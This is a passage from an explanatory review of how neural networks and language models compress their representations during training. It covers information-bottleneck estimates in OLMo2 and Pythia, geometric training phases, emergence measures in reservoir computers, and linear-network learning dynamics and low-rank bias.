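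1. Rescale each token's activity vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
2. Draw 100 random directions and measure how closely the vector points along each.
3. Turn the 100 similarities into weights that sum to 1, with the largest weights on the nearest directions.
4. Average these weights over all the tokens in a sample of text, and compute the entropy of the result.

The entropy H(Z) is high if the activity Z points in many different directions. Repeating the calculation for only the occurrences of one token x gives H(Z | X = x), and the information about the input is

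I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) H(Z | X = x)

If the activity for the word "dog" always points in much the same direction, while activity in general points in all directions, you can tell a lot from the activity about whether the word was "dog". Conklin and colleagues scale the entropies to run from 0 to 1 and average them over layers. They call I(X;Z) complexity. They compute I(Y;Z), which they call expressivity, in the same way, with Y standing for the tokens that come next. They repeat the analysis for sequences of two, three and four tokens, and stop at four because most longer contexts occur only once in any sample.

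This is still a form of binning, so the values depend on how heavily the third step weights the nearest directions. Conklin and colleagues adjust that setting to the width of each model, and they claim only that the estimates are useful for comparisons, not that they are the true entropies. The method avoids one problem with the 2017 measurements. If training only scaled up a layer's activity, the estimate would not change, because every direction would stay the same.

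In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, information about the output rose early in training. Information about the input then fell slowly for most of the remaining training, starting roughly when the loss began to level off. The pattern held with 50 random directions instead of 100 and on three collections of text. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly.

The results most resemble those from 2017 for single tokens, where the model lost information about the input but kept its information about the output. For sequences of three or four tokens, it lost information about both. Conklin and colleagues suggest this happens because the preceding and following text come from the same source, so a model can hardly compress one without compressing the other. A difference in training also matters for explaining the compression. The small classifiers could fit their training data almost completely,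 after which their weights could wander randomly, whereas a language model usually sees each text once and its loss keeps falling. Conklin and colleagues did not test whether random wandering of the weights causes the compression they found.

### How near to optimal

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin and colleagues report two phases and also conclude that language models learn an optimal compression of their training data. They measure optimality by the ratio I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z), which would be 1 if every bit a model kept about the input were also a bit about the output.

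The limit used for these models is the line I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z), because the calculation of the true information bottleneck limit stops converging for vocabularies above about 50,000 tokens. The paper acknowledges that this line is generally looser than the true limit, which may require a model to store more than one bit for each bit of prediction. A low ratio of I(Y;Z) to I(X;Z) could therefore mean that a model stores useless information or that the text does not permit a higher ratio. It is safer to compare models on the same text than to call any of them optimal.

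Models score closer to 1 as sequences get longer. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to a pressure in training to represent tokens in context, but rare sequences also push the ratio toward 1. If every four-token sequence in the sample occurred only once, each preceding sequence would match a single activity vector, and so would each following sequence. The two information estimates would then be equal, and the ratio would be 1 for any network, trained or untrained. Real samples are not quite this sparse, but Conklin and colleagues warn that their four-token estimates are noisy, and some models appear to cross the limit.

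The 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model expanded early in training, then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the limit. SmolLM2, an unrelated model with 1.7 billion parameters, also failed to approach it. These results are surprising because a smaller model has less room to store details and might be expected to compress more. But size alone does not determine whether a model compresses. In Pythia, an older family of open models, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. Conklin and colleagues conclude that a model needs enough parameters for the complexity of its data before it can compress them well, and that the larger Pythia model had not trained for long enough. Both explanations fit the results, but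 they remain conjectures because so few models were tested and no runs were repeated.

### Three phases in the geometry

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied some of the same models, but measured the variance of their activity instead of estimating information. They fed each checkpoint 15,000 passages of web text, recorded the last layer's activity at the final token of each passage, and computed its variances λ₁, λ₂, … along perpendicular directions.

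One of their two measures, RankMe, is an effective count of dimensions, like the participation ratio. It converts the variances into shares pᵢ that add up to 1 and takes the exponential of their entropy:

RankMe = exp ( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

For variances of 8, 1 and 1, RankMe is about 1.9, slightly above the participation ratio of 1.5. The other measure, α-ReQ, describes how fast the variances shrink from largest to smallest. It is the exponent α in the approximation λᵢ ∝ i^(−α). With α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth. Compact activity therefore has a low RankMe and a high α-ReQ.

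While the loss fell almost steadily, both measures changed direction during training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues divide the process into three phases:

- In the *warm-up* phase, while the learning rate is still increasing, activity collapses onto a few dominant directions. Text generated by an early checkpoint is repetitive and ignores the context.
- In the *entropy-seeking* phase, activity spreads out again and the effective number of dimensions grows two- or threefold.
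- In the *compression-seeking* phase, variance concentrates along the dominant directions and the effective number of dimensions falls.

They found this sequence in OLMo2 and Pythia models of several sizes, and in intermediate layers as well as the last. More phases may follow it, since they also saw signs of further expansion and compression late in the training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model.

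They linked the phases to different abilities. To measure memorisation, they compared Pythia's predictions with those of a statistical model. This model finds the longest stretch of the most recent text that also appears in the training data, and predicts whatever usually followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the matching stretch was four tokens or shorter in 72% of cases, so agreement between the two models mostly reflects memorisation of short phrases. Agreement rose during the entropy-seeking phase, peaked near its end, and levelled off or fell slightly afterwards.

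Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both later phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose abruptly, mostly in the compression-seeking phase. Li, Agrawal and colleagues interpret this rise as the learning of long-range context. That is plausible because a model has to use the whole question to answer it, but TriviaQA also tests how many facts a model has stored, and this comparison doesn't separate the two abilities.

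### Compression with nothing to model

To explain the phases, Li, Agrawal and colleagues built a toy network with two linear layers. The first turns each input into a few features, and the second turns these features into a score for each class. When they trained the network with cross-entropy, it went through all three phases.

The explanation depends on two tendencies of gradient descent. It learns frequent classes before rare ones, and it strengthens high-variance directions faster, at a rate proportional to their current strength. The frequent classes separate during warm-up, and activity then expands as the network becomes more confident about them. Because the network has fewer feature dimensions than classes, it reuses existing directions when the rare classes start to separate. The dominant direction gains the most, and RankMe falls.

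The compression-seeking phase disappeared when all classes were equally frequent, when the features had nearly as many dimensions as there were classes, or when squared error replaced cross-entropy. Language models normally meet all the conditions for compression, because some tokens are far more common than others, the vocabulary is much larger than the number of units in a layer, and the training loss is cross-entropy.

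The mathematical analysis of this toy network treats the inputs as mutually perpendicular vectors, so no hidden process connects them and the network can learn only which class goes with which input. Expansion followed by compression can therefore arise from uneven class frequencies, a narrow layer and gradient descent alone. This doesn't show that the same mechanism operates in a transformer, which is nonlinear and trained on related inputs, but it does mean that finding the three phases in a language model is not, by itself, evidence of a world model.

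### How far the two accounts agree

For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, both studies found a long late period of compression. Their results for other models fit together less well.

| Model | Information about the input (Conklin and colleagues) | Effective dimensions (Li, Agrawal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | Rises, then falls | Three phases |
| OLMo2 1B | Rises, then oscillates without approaching the limit | Three phases |
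| Pythia 1.4B | Rises, then falls | Three phases |
| Pythia 6.9B | Still rising late in training | Three phases |

The results need not contradict each other, because the spread of a network's variance across directions, which RankMe measures, can change independently of how much information the activity carries about the token. If each of a thousand tokens always produced its own point on a circle, the activity would have only two dimensions but would identify every token exactly. If the activity instead varied randomly in a thousand dimensions regardless of the token, its RankMe would be high but it would carry no information about the token.

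The studies also measured activity differently. Conklin and colleagues averaged over all layers and every position in the text, and discarded the length of each activity vector. Li, Agrawal and colleagues mostly used the last layer at the final position and kept the lengths. The results may differ because of these choices, or the Pythia 6.9B model may have been using fewer dimensions while still gaining information about particular tokens. Deciding between these explanations would require applying both measures to the same activity.

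*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) also supports the geometric account. Its models had 254 million parameters and were trained on about 100 billion tokens. RankMe again rose and then fell, though the turning point differed between layers. There is now evidence from several model families that the geometry expands and then compresses, but the corresponding fall in information about the input is less general.

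### What benchmark scores can show

Both accounts connect compression to ability. Conklin and colleagues compared 47 openly available models from six families on six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. Models with a higher optimality ratio for single tokens tended to score better (a rank correlation of 0.52), though the ratio did not predict instruction following (0.07). Models with lower complexity also tended to score better (−0.38), while expressivity alone was almost unrelated to scores (0.08). The best predictor was how much information a model's activity contained about which of two answers human raters had preferred (0.76), which is not a measure of compression.

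These comparisons are between finished models that also differ in age, training data and later fine-tuning, and models from one family share much of their design. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay that accompanies the paper, Conklin nevertheless writes that compression is "the reason why a model like an LLM can generalize so well". The correlations are compatible with that view, but they would look much the same if compression were a by-product of good training.

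Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, varying model size, amount of data, batch size and other settings. They focused on the matrix of weights that turns a model's final activity into a score for each token. A higher effective rank, meaning a less compact matrix, usually went with a lower loss. But among their 4-million-parameter models with a loss of around 6.5, the effective rank varied about eightfold. Batch size and weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, strongly affected the rank without reliably improving performance. The geometry of the final layer's activity varied little between training settings and did not explain differences in performance either. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that these measures mainly reflect training choices. This gives grounds for caution,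 but their models were far smaller than OLMo2 7B, so the result might not hold at that scale.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues correlate measures across the checkpoints of each model separately, so differences between models don't affect the correlations. SciQ accuracy was higher when RankMe was lower, with correlations from −0.62 to −0.89 in six models. This is weak evidence of a closer connection, because any two measures that change steadily during training tend to correlate. SciQ accuracy also improved in the entropy-seeking phase, when RankMe was rising, so the relationship reverses for part of training. They describe their findings as "primarily correlational".

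They also ran a test that counts against a simple link between compact activity and knowledge. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, OLMo2 7B's accuracy on SciQ fell from 97% to about 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When they removed those ten directions and kept the rest, accuracy was still about 97%. The information needed to answer these questions therefore lies largely outside the highest-variance directions.

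More compression does not always improve a model. Li, Agrawal and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and its RankMe fell throughout training, meaning its representations became more compressed. The trained model solved more competition mathematics problems than the original when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. This suggests that it had become more reliable on some problems while exploring fewer kinds of solution.

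The experiment by Cheng, Aletras and Valentino comes closer to testing cause and effect, because they changed part of the training. Before ordinary training on text, they trained one model on formal logical proofs and another on artificial bracket languages. Both ended with the same perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text) of 11.074, but the model trained on proofs had much more compact activity and averaged 87.4% on 17 simple language tasks, compared with 80.3% for the other. This doesn't show that compactness produced the skill, since the proofs may have taught useful operations and separately made the activity compact. Each condition also had only one full training run.

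None of these benchmarks can show whether a model represents the process that generated its data. A model gets the same score for correctly answering a science question whether it tracks the quantities involved, recalls a similar sentence or rules out unlikely options. Researchers also cannot check the model's activity for the complete hidden state behind web text, because no one knows all the hidden variables. In artificial systems such as Mess3 or the Lorenz attractor, they know these variables and can measure compression and the recovery of the hidden state separately during training.

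## Two kinds of compression that appear at different times

In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman track two kinds of compression as networks train. The data come from simulated systems, so the hidden variables are known. Parameter-space compression, defined earlier, is insensitivity to a network's settings. State-space compression is high when a representation predicts its own future better than the network's units do individually. Parameter-space compression rose almost at once, and some of that rise occurred even when the network trained on a meaningless target, whereas state-space compression rose later and only with the correct target.

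### A network with one trained layer

The networks have the architecture described earlier: 500 recurrent units with fixed random connections, a trained 10-unit layer and a linear readout. Engineers call the fixed recurrent part a reservoir. As Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, explain, a reservoir turns its input into many nonlinear combinations, which makes it easier for a linear readout to extract what it needs. The reservoir's activity Y follows the rule

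Yₜ = h tanh(W_res Yₜ₋₁ + W_in Xₜ + b) + (1 − h) Yₜ₋₁

Here X is the 10-dimensional signal, W_res and W_in hold the fixed weights, and b is a constant. The leak rate h controls how quickly the units respond. With h = 0.1, each unit keeps 90% of its previous activity at every step.

In a standard reservoir computer, training adjusts only the readout. Rajpal and Goodman also train the 10-unit layer, which has 5,010 adjustable numbers. They compute the readout with ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights, and use backpropagation to adjust the layer to reduce the remaining error.

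The 12 training sequences came from three chaotic systems (Lorenz, Rössler and Sprott B), randomly rotated into ten dimensions. Rajpal and Goodman tested the networks on 12 sequences with new rotations of the same systems, and on another 12 from two systems absent from training. The main runs had no input noise.

Measuring parameter-space compression requires many networks with different settings. Rajpal and Goodman drew 100 combinations of five settings, including the leak rate and the strength of the recurrent connections, all within 30% of values that had worked well. For each combination, they trained four networks, one from each of the same four sets of starting weights, for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. This gave an ensemble of 400 networks. They built 20 such ensembles, using five random reservoirs and four sets of data.

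### Scoring self-prediction

The representation V consists of the three directions along which the 10-unit layer's activity varies most. The score for state-space compression is

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ I(Yᵢ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

The self-prediction term, I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁), is the information V carries about its own next value. The sum adds up the information each of the 500 reservoir units, taken alone, carries about that value.

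In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) introduced Ψ as a test for emergence, meaning that a collective property has predictive power that no single part has. In one of their examples, on–off units take random values at each step, except that the number of active units tends to stay even or stay odd. If it does so with probability 0.9, knowing whether the number is even now gives 0.53 bits of information about whether it will be even at the next step. Knowing the state of any single unit gives none, so Ψ is 0.53 bits. Rosas and colleagues prove that a positive Ψ is sufficient for what they call causal emergence, although "causal" here refers only to prediction.

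A negative Ψ is inconclusive, because the sum it subtracts counts shared information once for every unit that carries it. Suppose all 500 units carry the same signal, V copies it, and each value of the signal gives 1 bit about the next. Then Ψ is 1 − 500 = −499 bits. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, reduce the problem by adding shared information back. In this example, their simplest correction adds back 499 times the information common to all the units. This brings Ψ to zero, which is correct because V predicts no more than the units do.

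Rajpal and Goodman describe their second-order correction as restoring the information that pairs of units share. In the formulas of Sas and colleagues, this correction concerns the information shared by all the units and by each group that leaves out one unit. Those groups are pairs only when there are three units. Rajpal and Goodman accept that some double counting remains with 500 units, and Ψ was negative throughout their experiment.

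### Guessing a network's settings

Λ, the score for parameter-space compression, is 1 minus the ratio of the information about the settings in the representation to the information about them in the raw activity. Rajpal and Goodman summarise the representation with a single number, F(V), which is the mutual information between V and the true hidden state. They summarise the reservoir's raw activity with F(Y), a set of 48 numbers giving the average and the logarithm of the variance along each of 24 fixed random directions.

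To estimate the two amounts of information, Rajpal and Goodman fit statistical models that predict which of the 100 combinations of settings a network has, one from F(V) and one from F(Y). They score the predictions on sequences that they did not use for fitting. Suppose F(Y), the reservoir summary, narrows the 100 combinations to 5 equally likely ones (4.3 bits), and F(V) narrows them only to 50 (1 bit). Then Λ is 1 − 1/4.3, or 0.77. If training reduced the information in F(V) until it ruled out only 11 of the 100 combinations, Λ would rise to 0.96.

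The comparison is uneven, since one number can hardly identify the settings as well as 48 can. This probably helps explain why Λ was already about 0.78 before training. Rajpal and Goodman found that the level of Λ depended on how many random directions they used, but it rose during training in each case. The rise is also easier to interpret than the level, because training does not change the reservoir. The denominator therefore stays constant, and any change in Λ comes from V.

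### When each score rose

Next-step prediction error fell throughout training on both the training sequences and the two test sets. V also gained information about the true hidden state.

On the training sequences, Λ rose from about 0.78 to 0.96, and half of this rise came by about epoch 8. It rose in all 20 ensembles. Ψ fell to its lowest point by about epoch 10, then rose for the rest of training. Half of that rise came by about epoch 40. Rajpal and Goodman put the gap between the two halfway points at about 32 epochs.

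The order of the halfway points depends partly on how Rajpal and Goodman define them. They measure the change in Λ from the start of training, but the change in Ψ from its lowest point. Λ had typically passed its halfway point by the time Ψ began to recover, so Ψ's halfway point had to come later. Ψ was also still rising when training stopped, so a longer run would probably have put its halfway point later still. Ψ's slow recovery after epoch 10 is a real difference between the two scores, but the figure of 32 epochs is specific to this set-up.

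The networks that Λ compares are also similar to begin with, since those in an ensemble share the same random draw of the reservoir and all their settings are within 30% of the optimum. A score near 1 therefore means that modest changes in five settings hardly affect how well V captures the hidden state. Rajpal and Goodman are more broadly interested in why different brains and different artificial networks arrive at similar representations, but this experiment tests a much narrower range of differences.

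Neither Λ nor Ψ measures how many dimensions the activity occupies. Rajpal and Goodman define V to have three dimensions at every epoch, whether the 10-unit layer concentrates its activity in three directions or spreads it over all ten. The timing of Λ and Ψ therefore doesn't show when the activity became compact, as measured by the participation ratio.

### Training on a meaningless target

Rajpal and Goodman repeated the training in two controls with wrong targets, using ten ensembles for each. In one, they shuffled the target in time within its sequence, so the network had to predict the value from a random moment. In the other, they took the target from a different sequence. The reservoir still received a chaotic but orderly signal in both, but learning how that signal develops no longer helped the network predict its target.

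Λ still rose to about 0.85 before levelling off. Ψ still dipped, but it never recovered. Over training, networks with the correct target gained 0.09 to 0.10 more in Λ than the controls did, and about 115 nats more in Ψ (a nat is about 1.44 bits). These differences were in the same direction in all ten matched pairs for each control.

Λ rose by 0.177 in total with the correct target. Subtracting the extra 0.09 to 0.10 leaves 0.077 to 0.087, so 43% to 49% of the gain does not need a correct target, assuming that what happens in the controls happens to the same extent when the target is correct. The proportion may be different for noisy input, where Λ levelled off near 0.95 in the controls and approached 1 with the correct target.

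This early part of parameter-space compression takes few passes through the data and does not require a meaningful target. It is also poor evidence of a world model, because Λ does not distinguish between capturing the hidden state equally well and capturing it equally badly, and training on a scrambled target does not reward capturing it well. The early rise must come from something other than learning how the systems change over time, such as the statistics of the input or the way gradient descent adjusts the layer.

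The later gain in Λ did depend on the correct target. By the end of training, F(V) held about 4% as much information about the settings as the reservoir summary, compared with about 15% in the controls. Learning the task apparently makes networks with different settings more alike in how well they capture the hidden state. This may simply be because they all approach the best encoding the layer allows.

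### What the recovery of Ψ consists of

Ψ recovers only with the correct target. This recovery may mark the point at which the network begins to model the system, but the connection is partly true by definition. The correct target is the signal's next value, and a network that predicts it well has to hold something close to the system's current state. That state largely determines the next one, so a V that holds it will also predict its own next value. Training on next-step prediction therefore directly raises the self-prediction term.

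The self-prediction term can explain only a small part of the 115-nat difference. Even if V predicted its own next value so well that only a millionth of the variance remained unexplained in each of its three directions, the Gaussian formula would give −½ ln(0.000001), or 6.9 nats, per direction, about 21 nats in total. The other 94 nats would have to come from the sum over units and its correction, or roughly 0.2 nats per unit. The main difference from the controls is therefore that single units carry less information about V's next value.

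Rajpal and Goodman describe such a representation as distributed. This describes where the network keeps its information, but does not establish that the network models the system. Rosas and colleagues simulated a flock of ten birds and took the flock's centre as V. When the birds circled tightly, the centre predicted its own movement well, yet Ψ was negative because the individual birds together carried even more information about that movement. The early dip in Rajpal and Goodman's networks could likewise occur without any loss of self-prediction, if V first aligned with activity that many units share.

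Even the size of Ψ is hard to interpret. Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, calculated it for a group of particles that move at random, with the group's centre of mass as V. With very many particles and no forces between them, Ψ is positive; for example, their formula gives about 0.74 nats between steps 10 and 11. When they connected the particles with weak springs, Ψ fell, because each particle then carried more information about the centre, while the centre's past predicted its future exactly as well as before. They conclude that a positive Ψ indicates that V behaves autonomously, but that the size of Ψ does not measure how emergent V is.

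Rajpal and Goodman can use only the magnitude of Ψ, because a negative sign is inconclusive. Their position is better than this comparison suggests, because their reservoir stays fixed during training and every change in Ψ comes from the trained layer. Even so, a higher Ψ is not necessarily better. A representation that never changed would carry no information about anything, so both terms would be zero and Ψ would be 0, which is higher than every value in their experiment. Ψ alone could not rule out this explanation for their networks, but the falling prediction error does.

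The Gaussian formula misses nonlinear dependence, which matters here because the systems are nonlinear. In the Lorenz equations, for example, reversing the signs of the first two variables leaves the behaviour of the third unchanged. The first and third variables are therefore uncorrelated over a long run, so the formula gives zero information between them at any one moment, even though they influence each other. The formula would also underestimate how much of the hidden state a network captures if the network encoded it nonlinearly, which affects Λ.

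With noise-free input, V's exact self-prediction would be infinite if V held the complete state, because the state determines its successor exactly. The finite estimate reflects how close to linear a single time step is, which depends on the length of the step. For example, if successive values of a signal have a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives 1.2 bits. If we sample the same signal ten times as often, and its correlation decays exponentially, neighbouring values have a correlation of about 0.99 and the estimate rises to 2.8 bits, although the network's model has not improved. Rajpal and Goodman acknowledge that the trend in Ψ depends on how finely they sample the data.

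### The same curve in other networks and in rats

Rajpal and Goodman first reported the dip and recovery of Ψ in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, again while the prediction error fell steadily. They call the fall in Ψ a memorisation phase and the rise a generalisation phase, and they connect the turning point with grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. The error curves in *Invariance before structure* give this interpretation little support. If the networks had memorised first and generalised later, their error on new rotations and new systems should have stayed high at first, but it fell from the start.

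Ψ also reached higher values on harder tasks. But Rajpal and Goodman made the tasks harder by spacing the samples further apart, which changes the information between neighbouring samples whatever the network does. They also divided Ψ by its size at the first epoch, which makes values harder to compare across tasks.

Rajpal and Goodman's analysis of the two terms is more informative. Trained networks with stronger self-prediction tended to have lower prediction error. Among networks with the same self-prediction, the error was higher when single units carried more information about V's next value. A distributed representation may therefore help prediction beyond the contribution of its self-prediction, though this is a correlation. They leave open whether a network could generalise without an emergent representation.

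They also compared Ψ with the information bottleneck objective, setting β to 1. The objective rose and then fell during training, changing direction later than Ψ did. But V is an exact linear function of the reservoir's activity, so the information between them is infinite, a problem that also affects other noiseless networks. The relative timing of the two curves therefore deserves little weight.

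The same paper applies Ψ to recordings from eight rats that learned to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped maze over eight sessions. The recordings came from the medial prefrontal cortex and from CA1, a part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation. For each session, Rajpal and Goodman trained a separate small network to predict the rat's next position and velocity from the firing rates of neurons in one region, then calculated Ψ for the network's narrow layer. In both regions, Ψ fell in the early sessions and rose in the later ones, and its estimated minimum came before the minimum of the network's prediction error.

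The resemblance to the artificial networks is limited. V belongs to a decoder that the researchers retrained from scratch for each session, so it may change because the rat behaves differently or because the electrodes pick up different neurons. Ψ tends to be lower in sessions with more recorded neurons because its formula subtracts a term for each one. The prediction error also rose in the final sessions, whereas in the artificial networks it kept falling as Ψ rose.

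The minima come from fitting a curve with three coefficients to eight sessions per animal. Such a curve has a turning point somewhere even when the underlying trend has none. Rajpal and Goodman did not measure Λ in the rats. They call for designed experiments to connect emergence with generalisation in animals, and they name a comparison across animals as a next step.

### Selecting reservoirs for emergence

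All of these results come from measuring Ψ while a network learns. Tolle and colleagues instead selected networks for a high Ψ and checked whether they predicted better. Their reservoirs had 100 units, connected according to a map of the human brain, and only the readout was trainable. After training, each network forecast a chaotic system for 1,000 steps by feeding its own predictions back in as input. They used the forecast as V. These networks had fewer units than Rajpal and Goodman's, and Ψ was often positive, so its sign could be informative.

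Tolle and colleagues evolved ten populations of 100 networks for 3,000 generations, repeatedly replacing the settings of the worse networks with altered ones. When they selected for low forecast error, Ψ rose as the error fell. Earlier forecasts better predicted later ones, and single units carried less information about the forecasts. When they selected for high Ψ, the error also fell, apart from temporary spikes. The spikes were largest when Ψ exceeded the levels found in networks selected for accuracy, so raising Ψ further does not always reduce the error.

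They also drew 4,000 networks with random settings and tested them on six chaotic systems. When Ψ was positive, forecasts usually succeeded, with a median probability of success above 0.8 for every system. For four of the six systems, forecasts usually failed when Ψ was not positive. Randomly rearranging the trained readout weights lowered Ψ sharply. In a reservoir selected for high Ψ, the trained readout almost always gave a positive value and the rearranged ones never did. An arbitrary mixture of the reservoir's units therefore does not necessarily produce a high Ψ.

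Some of this association again follows from the definition, since an accurate forecast of a smoothly changing system will predict its own next value well. The reverse is less obvious, because a forecast that settled into a simple repeating cycle could also predict itself well while being badly wrong about the system. Selecting for Ψ might therefore have favoured such cycles. One reason it did not may be that Tolle and colleagues fitted every readout to predict the system, including in the populations selected for Ψ, so selection was only among networks already trained on the correct task.

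Tolle and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that emergence causes good prediction. They could not change Ψ without changing other features of the reservoir's dynamics, and some hidden feature may raise both Ψ and accuracy. Wiring does not seem to be that feature, because randomly connected reservoirs did as well as those based on the brain. Selecting for Ψ sometimes helped networks forecast systems they had not been selected on, but the benefit varied by system.

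## Why compression is cheap to learn

Rajpal and Goodman's scrambled-target controls show that one kind of compression can appear within a few passes through the data, even with no meaningful target to learn. Results from other networks help explain why compression might be so easy to learn, but most concern how many directions a network uses, not how insensitive it is to its own settings.

"Cheap" can mean that compression takes few updates to the weights, that it appears even with a meaningless target, or that it costs nothing in training loss. A mechanism can be cheap in one of these senses and not in another. No single theorem or experiment shows that compression is cheap in general. The claim combines separate results about different networks and, in places, different kinds of compression:

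| Mechanism | Few updates? | No correct target? | No cost in training loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow layer limits the dimensions | Yes, it needs none | Yes | Only if the task needs no more dimensions |
| Training learns strong directions first | Yes | Yes, though more slowly | No, weak directions are still missing |
| Training prefers low-rank solutions | Not shown | Only if few directions can fit the target | Yes, if a low-rank solution fits as well |
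| Predicting one's own representation permits a constant | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
| Classifiers merge inputs with the same label | No, it typically comes late | In principle | Yes |
| Small datasets favour simple rules | Few examples, which is not the same | Not shown | Not necessarily |

### A narrow layer

A layer of k units produces k numbers for each input, so its activity can have at most k dimensions, whether its weights are random or trained. Rajpal and Goodman's 10-unit layer is therefore limited to ten dimensions before training starts, whatever the target.

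A narrow layer limits the linear dimension of its own activations, but not of those in later layers. If a single unit outputs t, the next layer can compute t, t² and t³, which vary in three linear directions even though the points lie on a curve of intrinsic dimension 1.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, worked out how a narrow layer limits a network whose layers are all linear. Their network multiplies the input by one weight matrix and then another, and learns by gradient descent on the squared error. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, as they assume, everything the network can learn is in the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the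 outputs, and has a strength s.

With k hidden units, the network can hold at most k modes, and gradient descent learns the k strongest. Any other selection is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Suppose the strengths are 10, 5 and 1. With two hidden units, the network learns the two stronger modes, and its squared error is 1² = 1 above what a wider network could reach. With one hidden unit, the excess is 5² + 1² = 26. A narrow layer adds no error only if the task has no more modes than the layer has units.

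### Strong directions first

The same linear network learns its modes at very different speeds. Let u be the strength that the network has learned for a mode so far, which starts near zero and rises to s. If the starting weights keep the modes from interfering with each other, Saxe and colleagues show that

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. While u is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s, because the gradient for each layer's weights is proportional to the other layer's weights. The solution is

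u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

where u₀ is the starting value. The learning time is therefore roughly τ/s, apart from a logarithmic factor.

If two modes with strengths 10 and 1 both start at u₀ = 0.001, the strong mode reaches half its final strength at 0.46τ and the weak one at 3.45τ. With a learning rate of 0.001, these times are about 460 and 3,450 passes through the data. After 1,000 passes, the network has learned practically all of the strong mode (10.0) and almost none of the weak one (0.007).

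In this set-up, the variance of the hidden activity along each mode is proportional to u, so we can track the participation ratio during training. It starts at 2 because the two modes initially have equal variance. By 1,000 passes it has fallen to 1.00, and it ends at about 1.2. The hidden layer is therefore most compact partway through training, and becomes less compact as the network learns the rest of the task. Becoming compact takes few updates here, but it leaves some error. At 1,000 passes the network has removed about 99% of the error it can remove, and removing the remaining 1% requires the second direction.

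This staging requires more than one layer. In a network with a single weight matrix, the corresponding equation is τ dw/dt = s − w, and both modes reach half their final strength at the same time, 0.69τ.

The equations apply to any correlations, including chance ones. Scrambling the targets would typically weaken the correlations and slow learning, but the correlations would still differ in strength, and the network would still learn the strongest first. Strong directions can also be meaningful. Saxe and colleagues tested the theory on 32 items whose features came from a branching tree, like a family tree of species. In such data the strongest directions separate the largest branches, so an early, compact representation captures the broadest categories.

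Small random starting weights gave learning curves close to the theoretical ones. So did a nonlinear network with tanh units, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this is "likely to be problem dependent". In *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning in deep linear networks* (2018), random weights first have to line up with the modes, which delays learning, especially in deeper networks. Stronger modes line up sooner, so they are still learned first. According to a review, *Neural networks* (2023), deep linear models also describe some forms of nonlinear self-supervised learning well.

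When nonlinear networks start with very small weights, researchers often see the loss alternate between plateaus and sudden drops as the network's complexity grows. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that formal results cover linear networks and some two-layer nonlinear ones with particular training data, but the full sequence remains unproved for deeper networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) extends the theory to the first step in deep ReLU networks, where it finds a bias towards low rank, but the evidence for later steps is experimental.

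### Low-rank bias

Training can also favour compact solutions permanently. Weight decay adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights to the loss. In a linear network with L weight matrices, many settings of the weights produce the same overall matrix A, and *Implicit bias of SGD in L₂-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) gives the smallest penalty among them:

R(A; L) = L (s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …)

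Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values of A, which measure how much it amplifies each independent direction. To amplify one direction by s, the L layers need gains that multiply to s. The sum of the squared gains is smallest when each gain is s^(1/L), and that minimum is L s^(2/L).

Compare a matrix with singular values (2, 0), which uses one direction, and a matrix with singular values (1, 1), which uses two. The sums in brackets are:

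| Weight matrices, L | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.07 | 2 |

With a single matrix, the weight decay penalty is lower when the same total of singular values is spread over two directions than when it is concentrated in one. With two matrices the penalties are equal, and with more than two the penalty is lower for a single direction. In a very deep network, each nonzero singular value adds about 1 to the penalty, whatever its size, so the penalty is close to the rank. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) describes the same progression, from a convex penalty that favours low rank to rank minimisation.

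If more than one matrix fits the training data, the network can compress in this way without increasing the training loss. Suppose a network with two inputs and two outputs has to copy its inputs, and the two inputs are equal in every training example, as in (1, 1) and (3, 3). A matrix that copies each input separately has singular values (1, 1), while one that sends the average of the inputs to both outputs has singular values (1, 0). Both fit the training data perfectly, but the averaging matrix has half the penalty at any depth.

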